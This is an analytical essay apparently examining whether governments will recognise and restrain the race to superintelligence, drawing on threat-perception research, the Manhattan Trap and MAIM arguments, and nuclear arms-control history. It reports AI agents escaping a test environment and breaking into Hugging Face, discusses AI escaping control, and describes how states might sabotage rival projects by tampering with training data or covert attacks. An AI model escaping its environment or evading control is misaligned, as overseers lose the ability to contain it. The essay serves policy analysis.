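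Development has been much more public than that. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was in the news, but people disagreed about what it meant. Fortune (2026) reported panic among those who fear advanced AI, while others called the incident a marketing stunt. A commentary from the University of Sydney blamed poor security at OpenAI and described talk of an agent "going rogue" as a way of shifting blame from the company to the technology.

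Muehlhauser asked whether signs would be visible, but the argument from self-preservation also requires leaders to read those signs as evidence about superintelligence. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to doubt that they will. An AI that makes clumsy mistakes and leaves people time to shut it down is not the kind that could defeat humanity, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, a government might tighten the rules on terrorists and laboratories without restricting research towards superintelligence.

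An obvious remedy is to agree in advance on what would count as a sign. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed warning levels for this purpose. Its *Q&A* on the scheme says the aim is to turn a "diffuse, abstract risk" into signals that show policymakers when to intervene. Officials who had already accepted the scale would find it harder to explain an incident away, though they could still argue about which level it belonged to.

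In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects those in power to drop their attachment to liberty and economic diffusion once the danger is visible enough, and to insist that developers ask their permission first. This prediction is plausible, but it does not show that governments would coordinate with each other. A government that has taken charge of its own developers may feel safe enough to let them continue.

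### Barnett's case that society responds by default

The fullest defence of the hopeful view came ten years after Muehlhauser's posts, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023). Barnett criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", which he found in many stories about AI catastrophe. In one, by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-made virus kills about a thousand people, another AI tries to escape its data centre, and the public forgets each episode as quickly as an oil spill. The commentator Stefan Schubert had replied that harm from a new technology that grows more powerful each year should frighten people more than an oil spill, which they understand and don't expect to lead to worse ones.

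Barnett thought that 2023 had proved Schubert right. He pointed to much the same events as Roussel and colleagues later did, including the extinction statement and the Biden administration's executive order, and noted that they had happened while AI was still fairly harmless. He gave three reasons to expect more such responses. People think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. AI's capabilities would improve noticeably over years, leaving time to demonstrate and study the dangers. And people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

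He also estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. For example, a regulator might require developers to test a model in a simulated world, or to have a second model check its answers for lies.

Barnett later stressed that he was predicting stricter policies as the evidence and AI's capabilities grew, not calling existing policies sufficient. He saw no strong evidence for an indefinite worldwide pause. He worried more about clumsy rules, and cited a 1998 American copyright law that made it a crime to bypass digital locks even when nobody infringed a copyright. So he could be right that regulation will become stricter even if leaders never come close to a moratorium.

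In reply to Barnett, Harrison Durland asked how often political talk of this kind leads to action, since governments might delay it, water it down or divert it to lesser risks before moving on to the next crisis. Barnett had also argued from the timing that impressive language models, more than any campaign, had caused the change in political attention. Ulrik Horn suggested that politicians were paying attention partly because think tanks concerned about AI had spent years trying to persuade them. Another commenter added that this groundwork had made it easier for scientists like Hinton and Bengio to speak up. If Horn was right, the events of 2023 show how leaders respond to a long effort at persuasion, and are weaker evidence of what they would do unprompted.

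Leaders' concern has risen and fallen since then. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and at the Paris summit the next month policymakers turned away from existential risk, even though AI had improved. Attention returned with the incidents of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2* as only 15 pages long and fairly straightforward. This gives some support to Barnett's forecast, which has until 2035 to come true. But he expected concern to build up with the evidence, and so far it has followed events instead, so leaders could lose interest if the signs of danger come years apart.

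### What research on threat perception predicts

Political scientists have studied for decades how leaders recognise threats, mostly from other states. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision-makers fit new information to what they already believe, so ambiguous evidence tends to strengthen those beliefs. He also argued that they overestimate how centralised and deliberate other governments are, and so suspect a plan where there was only accident or confusion.

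In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), written with Jervis and Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein examined Israel's failure to foresee the war of October 1973, a case in which a government's survival instinct should have been at its sharpest. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft to strike deep into Israel. When Egyptian forces massed along the Suez Canal, analysts concluded that they were on exercise. Analysts used a reasonable theory about Egypt to explain away plentiful signs of an attack, even though they knew the enemy well and the stakes were enormous.

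Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how leaders and their intelligence services judged a rival's intentions. Her cases are Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. The intelligence services relied mainly on the rival's military capabilities. Leaders focused on information they found vivid, particularly their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and more readily accepted evidence that fit their beliefs.

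None of these scholars was writing about AI, so applying their work to superintelligence involves some guesswork. No one would intend a loss of control, so a president cannot judge the threat by meeting a foreign leader face to face. His most vivid experience of AI may be a chatbot that helped him, or a stock market that rose because of it. Most people who read a report about how a future system might behave will give it less weight than experiences like these.

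Leaders used to looking for intentions may also wrongly attribute an incident to people, such as a negligent company or foreign plotters. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing each dismissed Amodei's warnings as a ploy to help the other. Jervis's work would lead us to expect such reactions, but political convenience could explain them equally well.

Leaders are likely to worry more about a familiar rival than about a danger they have never faced. Bengio worried in 2024 that if general intelligence was close and nobody had found safe methods, leaders might fear a rival's supremacy more than loss of control. Centuries of war had made the first danger concrete, while the second still looked speculative. He doubted that decision-makers who had heard of catastrophic risk were picturing it vividly enough to take unusual steps.

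This research probably makes leaders look worse than they are. Much of it began with unforeseen wars and surprise attacks, and people write fewer books about threats that leaders judged correctly. Governments have also responded to dangers that nobody intended, including asteroids and the thinning of the ozone layer. Vivid impressions can also work against complacency. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his mind about Soviet intentions within a few years, and a leader who watched an AI system defeat its operators might learn more from that than from many reports.

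### The case that leaders are right to be unconvinced

Treating disbelief as a failure of perception assumes that the danger is real and fairly close. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, argued that it wasn't close. It described policymakers as inclined to dismiss fears about existential risk, and concluded that for the time being this was "all to the good", because researchers and officials with limited resources had more urgent harms to deal with. (The page discloses that Meta, which develops AI, is an unrestricted donor to Brookings.)

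The argument depended on slow progress. In July 2025 Brookings found no sign of the rapid improvement of earlier years and "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. That assessment is much less convincing now, because agents that can break into another company's systems have technical skills well beyond those of many technicians. The argument now sets a higher standard. In an August 2026 essay from their list *At a glance*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that agents can't yet do *open-ended* AI research.

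Brookings' advice also applied only for a time. The commentary accepted that nobody had solved the problem of aligning an AI's goals with its developers' intentions, and that building superintelligence without progress on it would be extremely risky. It said protective measures would become necessary as general intelligence approached. Someone who fully agreed with the commentary in 2025 might now conclude that those measures are necessary.

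Many sceptics in 2026 no longer base their case on AI being weak. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. But he told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI was a "made-up risk" which owed its prominence to science fiction. He could not rule it out, but he ranked it with an alien invasion and thought leaders should worry about biological and nuclear war first.

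*p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar argument, drawing on its two authors' long experience of environmental predictions of doom. They say they have no expertise in AI, but argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more closely than people admit, and that the remedies are usually less sweeping than either side of the debate supposes. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, though they think such software could do terrible damage without it.

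*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presents the most developed version of the sceptical case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly because people needed decades to build them into their lives and businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent, and argue that humans can and should stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If AI is normal, its worst effects will probably be familiar ones such as inequality, and extreme measures against superintelligence would make matters worse. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies might entrench those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

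In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were researching them. He also said policymakers should take AI seriously but expect its effects to unfold over decades.

The incidents of 2026 partly changed the two authors' views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from September 2026, they agree with security experts that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they reject the view that old security techniques are enough. They also sound less relaxed about control than they did in 2025, and now write that keeping more capable agents under control is not a solved problem and will require adequate investment. They want companies to be liable for what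 their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies are run. A leader who took this advice would regulate developers at home and see no need for a joint halt.

Bengio had answered most of these arguments in 2024. He told those who wanted to deal with present harms first that nobody asks campaigners to keep quiet about climate change for fear of distracting attention from child labour. He thought people worried about either kind of harm should be allies, since they all want public oversight of AI. He told those who thought general intelligence was decades away that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. Because the stakes were so high, he wanted very strong evidence before anyone concluded that there was nothing to worry about, and he thought most of the arguments he had heard fell well short of that.

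The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the principle behind that last reply, which is that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Kaplan, in comparing AI extinction with aliens, claims that it is improbable enough to ignore. Bengio thinks 5 per cent is far too high for that. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a July 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy and make speculation look like measurement. Bengio partly agrees. He would not base policy on surveys alone, but he considers experts' intuitions an important signal, and he would act on the qualitative arguments even without any numbers.

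*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 Substack reply by oliviahelens, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain some of the essay's appeal to governments, which would rather not give up growth or a lead over a rival. But people's motives for believing the essay don't show whether it is correct, and those who have spent their careers warning about AI also have reasons to want to be right.

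The sceptics' best point is that Price's principle gives a leader reason to keep watching an unlikely danger, but no way to decide how much to sacrifice to prevent it. Funding research, inspecting laboratories and preparing for emergencies would be worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe were small, and Narayanan and Kapoor already support some of this. A moratorium would require a far greater sacrifice. Bengio is willing to find the cure for cancer "a bit later" in exchange for safety, and many people would agree with him if the delay were short. But to accept a delay of decades, a leader who isn't already persuaded would need much stronger evidence of the danger than there is now.

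## Could belief in superintelligence make leaders race for it?

A leader who becomes convinced that superintelligence is possible may race to build it rather than show restraint. People who warn about superintelligence often say that it could invent new weapons in days, defeat any army and bring down governments. A defence minister who believes this may decide that the country must have it before anyone else does. The warning would then speed up the development it was meant to prevent.

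### The backfire problem

People on internet forums about AI safety have argued for years about whether warning governments about superintelligence would backfire by making them race to build it. Those who think so often cite the atomic bomb, which governments built after scientists told them it was possible. They also argue that because nobody can prove a superintelligence would escape control, a government has to allow for the possibility that one might stay under control. In that case, a country without one would be at the mercy of a country that had one, so building it looks like the safer choice.

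One participant said the disagreement depends on how much more an uncontrollable system could do than the best system people can control. If it could do only twice as much, governments should build quickly, because their controlled systems could help defeat any that escaped. If it could do a thousand times as much, they shouldn't build at all. Nobody knows how to measure this ratio, and a government that is unsure may well plan for the lower figure.

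Others reply that the problem is how people describe the danger. They would compare superintelligence to a device that was built to supply energy but would crack the planet open as soon as anyone switched it on. No government would want to be first to build that. The writer who suggested the comparison conceded that most people find it hard to connect intelligence with an explosion. A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate whether superintelligence would escape human control, whereas physicists might be able to calculate whether the device would explode, and a leader could ask a second team to check the result. The comparison will therefore mostly persuade people who already think superintelligence would escape.

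Worry about backfiring has had drawbacks too. One forum writer regretted that people concerned about AI had spent a decade assuming governments would want it for military purposes, which kept them from trying an approach that might have worked better. The writer also thought soldiers might be more cautious than Silicon Valley, because soldiers are used to thinking about adversaries and Silicon Valley overestimates its ability to control what it creates.

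Officials' reactions give some support to both sides. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the United States should out-compete China commercially and militarily, and should get AI to its armed forces in days. But he also said "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived", and he was open to a deal with Beijing if adequate verification proved possible. Two former national security officials, Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. All three took superintelligence seriously and did not conclude that the United States should race for it.

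Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on the other hand, said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article on the website of Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026). Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, was among the officials behind the American controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. So at least one person who knew the arguments about extinction well went on to help hold back a rival. This is weak evidence that those arguments lead officials to race, though, because someone who wanted to slow AI down everywhere might also start with chip controls.

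### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes his claim that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He feared that a dictatorship that got it first could make its rule permanent.

Aschenbrenner used loss of control as a further reason to race. He thought that only a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment and give up some of that lead to work on safety. Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a better argument than denying the danger, because if two countries are level, neither can stop to fix a problem without falling behind.

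In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The following month, Katzke and Futerman judged that this thinking had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. Most people in Washington wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

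Opponents of a ban rely on a related argument. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, says that even a temporary halt could erode the advantages that democracies have over China. It recalls that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them. On 27 October 2025, AEI warned that the prohibition's supporters risked freezing progress, according to Ground News' *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). The prohibition would have lasted until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

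The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) made a similar argument about Sanders and Casar's bill, saying that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks. This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one to a joint halt. The Soviet example is more relevant to a joint halt, because the Soviet Union had agreed to the treaty it broke.

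To justify a race, one has to believe that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, that the rival won't stop, and that the winner will keep enough control over the superintelligence to use it. Aschenbrenner's argument for racing also requires a lead long enough to leave time for solving the control problem. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that people used to estimate China was about seven months behind, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. He also described how Chinese developers copied American advances, partly by opening accounts on the leading models and learning from their answers. Seven months is a short time to work out how to control a superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to do, and copying would shorten the lead.

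### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the racers' assumptions are true, a race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for the country that started it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, meaning the power to overcome even a nuclear-armed state, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

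War is the most immediate danger. If an American system could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

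If Chinese spies can steal the project's research, the American lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them gives China a stronger motive to attack.

Winning the race could also endanger the winning country's own political system. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a race to defend democracy could end in a coup. This ought to worry legislators and voters, but it might attract a president or party leader who expected to be one of those few.

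Katzke and Futerman do not think knowing all this would be enough to stop a race. In their example, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, but that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if they hold back. They regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so they build. An agreement would persuade them to hold back if it cut China's chance of building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

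As in Roussel and colleagues' model, the choice also depends on how bad leaders think extinction would be compared with Chinese dominance. If China would run the same 10 per cent risk of losing control, American leaders who considered extinction more than 2.25 times as bad would do better to hold back, even without an agreement.

### Is a system powerful enough to win also hard to control?

The most original claim in *The Manhattan Trap* is that anyone who expects superintelligence to win wars should also expect it to be hard to control. Katzke and Futerman divide the risk into how bad a loss of control would be and how likely it is.

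Their first point is persuasive. If a system could defeat every army in the world, it could also defeat the army of the state that built it. A country might instead win with tools that have no goals of their own, such as sensors that reveal every submarine. Those tools couldn't rebel, but if the country needed a superintelligence to invent them, it would still have to control the superintelligence.

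The argument about the likelihood of losing control rests on speed. On this argument, a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. A leap would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control, and the old methods may not work on a far more capable system. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine AI taking over AI research, with 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If that made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think losing control would then be highly likely, partly because nobody could safely rehearse the later stages.

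A country might also pull ahead gradually. Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely, because rivals would see defeat coming and act, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. Both reasons are open to doubt. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned a little over $53 billion across three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Spending on that scale and chip controls might together sustain a growing lead for some time. China might also decide that attacking a nuclear power was too dangerous. An American leader who expected the lead to keep growing and China not to attack could hope to win slowly, with more time to work on control.

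This part of the trap therefore depends on the danger of war. If rivals would intervene, a country could win only through a sudden leap, and sudden leaps are hard to control. If they wouldn't, a gradual lead could also win, so racing would carry less risk of both war and loss of control. Aschenbrenner can't easily argue that racing is safer for this reason, since he expected the decisive period to be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI.

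Katzke and Futerman also claim slightly more than they show. They say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they conclude that the racers' assumptions imply a high probability of it. Their reasoning shows only that accepting those assumptions commits someone to a higher probability than rejecting them would. A leader who put the risk at one in a million could raise that estimate to one in a thousand and still go ahead.

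### Doubts about decisive advantage

The case for racing to superintelligence weakens if the winner wouldn't gain much. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations raises the question of what would happen between the first country reaching superintelligence and the second to put the winner in a categorically different position. If the second country got there a few months later and nothing irreversible had happened in between, the winner would have gained very little. The commentary also suggests that China may be pursuing an entirely different goal.

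Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the technology it has committed to.

Rendall and his co-authors leave open whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and compare the discussion to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Some analysts think superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

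Such doubts make racing less attractive, but they also weaken the argument for a treaty. A leader who thinks superintelligence would bring only a modest and temporary lead has less reason to fear a rival's project, and may also doubt that the machine could overpower its makers. Fearon questions how anyone can usefully define something we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable.

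Even mistaken beliefs about decisive advantage could start a war. If each side thinks the other may soon be able to strike first and win, both may be quick to attack in a crisis. For now, Rendall and his co-authors expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They point out that this complacency makes leaders underestimate the danger of losing control but also makes a preventive war less likely. Convincing leaders that superintelligence is coming could therefore increase the risk of war, especially if they hear about its military power before they hear how hard it is to control.

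Rendall and his co-authors criticise what Aschenbrenner expects to happen after an American victory. His plan depends on China not starting a war while it falls behind, and then either submitting to a safety regime or losing its weapons without unacceptable harm. It also depends on the American government caring enough about safety to slow down once it can. They doubt that it would, because the administration seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would share human goals. They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

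### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that governments could refrain from building superintelligence even if their leaders don't fear losing control of it. In their view, a rival's project threatens a state whether or not the rival keeps control. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate other states. They therefore expect a state to disable a rival's project that is nearing completion, and they expect governments that foresee this not to attempt one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

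The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was building, perhaps through a flaw in its engineers' phones. Saboteurs could then tamper with the training data so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, hackers could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and missiles could follow. In the final step, a government could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centres would offer limited protection, because it would raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars and make construction take three to five times as long, giving rivals years to interfere.

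Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this standoff already exists but must be maintained. They say governments should tell each other in advance which acts would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre running ordinary chatbots by mistake. The threat of sabotage would give each side some leverage to demand those inspections.

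They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect to fail because militaries want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt. They also reject an American Manhattan Project because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait quietly for it to succeed.

### Can fear of a rival replace fear of the machine?

MAIM still depends on persuading governments. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that its threats deter only if each government takes superintelligence seriously and knows that a rival does too. Each must also be confident that the rival would attack its project, and that the attack would succeed or lead to total war. He expects governments to be tempted to pretend that nothing is happening, and notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that no one would go far enough to stop it.

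The threat may also be hard to believe. Rendall and his co-authors find it difficult to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, although they think war more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. By then there might be little time left. Mowshowitz doubts that sabotage short of war would achieve much, because a company can restore its work from backups, and human infiltrators will matter less as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. He is not sure that even a well-funded effort would delay a project by months, or that a few months would help.

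Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend cyberattacks that leave few traces, because training runs often go wrong anyway and the victim may blame bad luck. Such an attack could delay a project without causing a diplomatic crisis. But a government that doesn't know it has been attacked won't be deterred from trying again.

If deterrence fails, fear of a rival makes loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials with the same attitude might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. An American president terrified of Chinese superintelligence will hold back if he expects China to wreck an American project, but will race if he expects it only to protest.

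A leader who holds back only because of threats has a reason to evade them, for instance by hiding the project or protecting it better, but neither step would reduce the danger for a leader who fears losing control of the superintelligence itself. That second leader's threats to stop a rival's reckless project would also be more credible, because they would have reason to act even if the project had no chance of establishing dominance. A leader who dismisses the risk of losing control would intervene only to prevent a rival's victory, and might wait too long to be sure that the rival was about to win.

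Rendall and his co-authors suggest that even hostile governments could cooperate by sharing methods of keeping AI under control. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevented the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, but a government that doubts anyone could lose control of it will probably see little reason to give its rival useful research.

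## What does history show about governments and newly discovered dangers?

The nuclear locks were a small case of cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had already failed at a much larger one. In 1946 they discussed putting atomic energy under international control, but neither would accept the other's terms. People often cite that failure when they ask whether rivals can restrain a dangerous technology. Governments have done better with some other dangers, including radioactive fallout and the thinning of the ozone layer. We can compare the cases by asking who gave the warning, what the leaders believed, and what they agreed to do.

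### Bohr's failure in 1944

Scientists persuaded governments fairly quickly that an atomic bomb was possible. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the danger of a German bomb, and British scientists concluded by 1941 that an atomic bomb could be ready in time for use in the war. The British then prodded the Americans into a full-scale programme, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The obvious response to the warning was to build the bomb before Germany did.

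Roosevelt discussed "after-war control" of the atomic bomb with his science adviser Vannevar Bush in October 1941, but nothing followed. Few officials knew about the bomb project, and they were mostly concerned with whether it would work.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the best-known attempt to interest leaders in controlling atomic energy while the bomb was still secret. According to The New York Review of Books, he had close friends among Russian scientists and was certain that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not outlast the war. He also knew that thermonuclear reactions could make bombs far more powerful. He therefore expected an unprecedented arms race and wanted to approach the Soviet Union before it began. He believed that nobody could control atomic energy effectively without a much more open world.

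Roosevelt was sympathetic to Bohr's idea and suggested finding out what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected it, as the CERN Courier recounts. Bohr then tried again in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), describing the success of the American project and warning that the weapon could change relations between countries.

Churchill had no doubts about the bomb's importance. He had told Bush that unless Britain and America worked together, Germany or Russia might build it first and use it for "international blackmail". He wanted an Anglo-American monopoly that would win the war and then keep the peace, and Bohr's account of the bomb's power could only make it look more valuable to him.

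In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and signed a note rejecting the suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb in order to seek an international agreement. The text in the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) also orders enquiries into Bohr's activities. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) says the note reflects Churchill's "immense distrust" of Bohr.

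Roosevelt didn't show the note to his advisers. When he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement he had signed. Churchill had to send them a photograph of the British copy, as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* shows.

Bush had meanwhile guessed what Roosevelt wanted and feared that it would drive the Soviets to build their own bomb. He and another official, James Conant, estimated that the Soviets could do so in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information, overseen by an international body with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, passed the proposal on to Roosevelt, so he never read the fullest case for control that his own officials had written.

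### The Baruch Plan

Before the first test, Stimson warned Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, that the bomb might completely destroy modern civilisation (Weiner, 2023). In May, Stimson also told a committee of senior officials that it might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up" or a means of securing world peace.

The officials disagreed about what to do. Bush and Conant wanted scientific openness under international control. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to build as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets would need twenty years to catch up, but they took four. Officials who accepted his estimate had far less reason to bargain than those who believed Bush and Conant.

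The committee tentatively recommended both nuclear superiority and an agreement with Moscow. It also advised Truman to tell the Soviets about the bomb and suggested that he might propose talks on its future. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so he could see how much his ally was holding back.

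The Americans eventually proposed international control in a report of March 1946 by a committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal. A new international authority would own the materials and plants anyone would need to make a bomb, and the plan relied on this ownership more than on inspections. The authority's staff would develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The report left out punishments to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

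When Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations in June, he added a demand for "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, with no veto in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and deciding later how to enforce the ban, and he refused to give up the veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes what followed as a debate in name only. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote in December, and by early 1947 the plan was dead.

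Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Either the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to outsiders while the Americans still had bombs, or the Americans would have had to give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. A better sequence of steps might have narrowed the disagreement, but it is doubtful that Stalin wanted an agreement at all. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The Americans never considered concessions on the overall proposal, because they were demobilising and feared the Soviet troops in Europe.

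Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this period for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical proposals can win broad support when a technology looks dangerous enough, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). A government can endorse international control because it expects the other side to refuse. The American offer went further than a speech, but it is weak evidence that Truman cared more about the danger to humanity than about the advantage over Moscow.

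### Test bans, missiles and a change of mind

Later dangers often led to more cooperation, although some of the agreements asked very little of the countries that signed them.

| Danger | Who warned | What leaders believed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from nuclear tests | Scientists and an alarmed public | Testing harmed their own people, and the Cuban crisis had nearly led to war | A ban in 1963 on all but underground tests |
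| Spread of nuclear weapons | Officials and scientists | More nuclear states would be dangerous for both superpowers | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
| Biological weapons | Scientists and diplomats | American leaders saw little military use for them | A ban in 1972, without inspections |
| Missiles in Europe | Scientists and peace movements | The other side feared war too | A treaty in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, with inspections |
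| Thinning ozone layer | Atmospheric chemists | The science was sound and the cure affordable | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 |
| Pandemics | Public health experts | The danger was real, but their own citizens came first | The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 |

The test ban left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. It removed most of the fallout, but the arms race continued. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier for the two superpowers to accept because most of its restrictions fell on other countries. The superpowers promised only to negotiate in good faith about their own weapons, with no timetable. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between them to limit the spread of the bomb.

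The best example of rival leaders changing their minds comes from the 1980s. Ronald Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years and didn't need persuading that they were dangerous, but he changed his mind about the Soviets. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". The next month a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet officials. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many top Soviet leaders were afraid of an American attack.

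When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet economy was weak and he had good reasons to cut military spending. The Chernobyl accident the following year showed him what radiation from a single reactor could do. He later said that research on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the planet, had also influenced him. His recollection may be unreliable, and he might have sought arms control agreements for economic reasons anyway.

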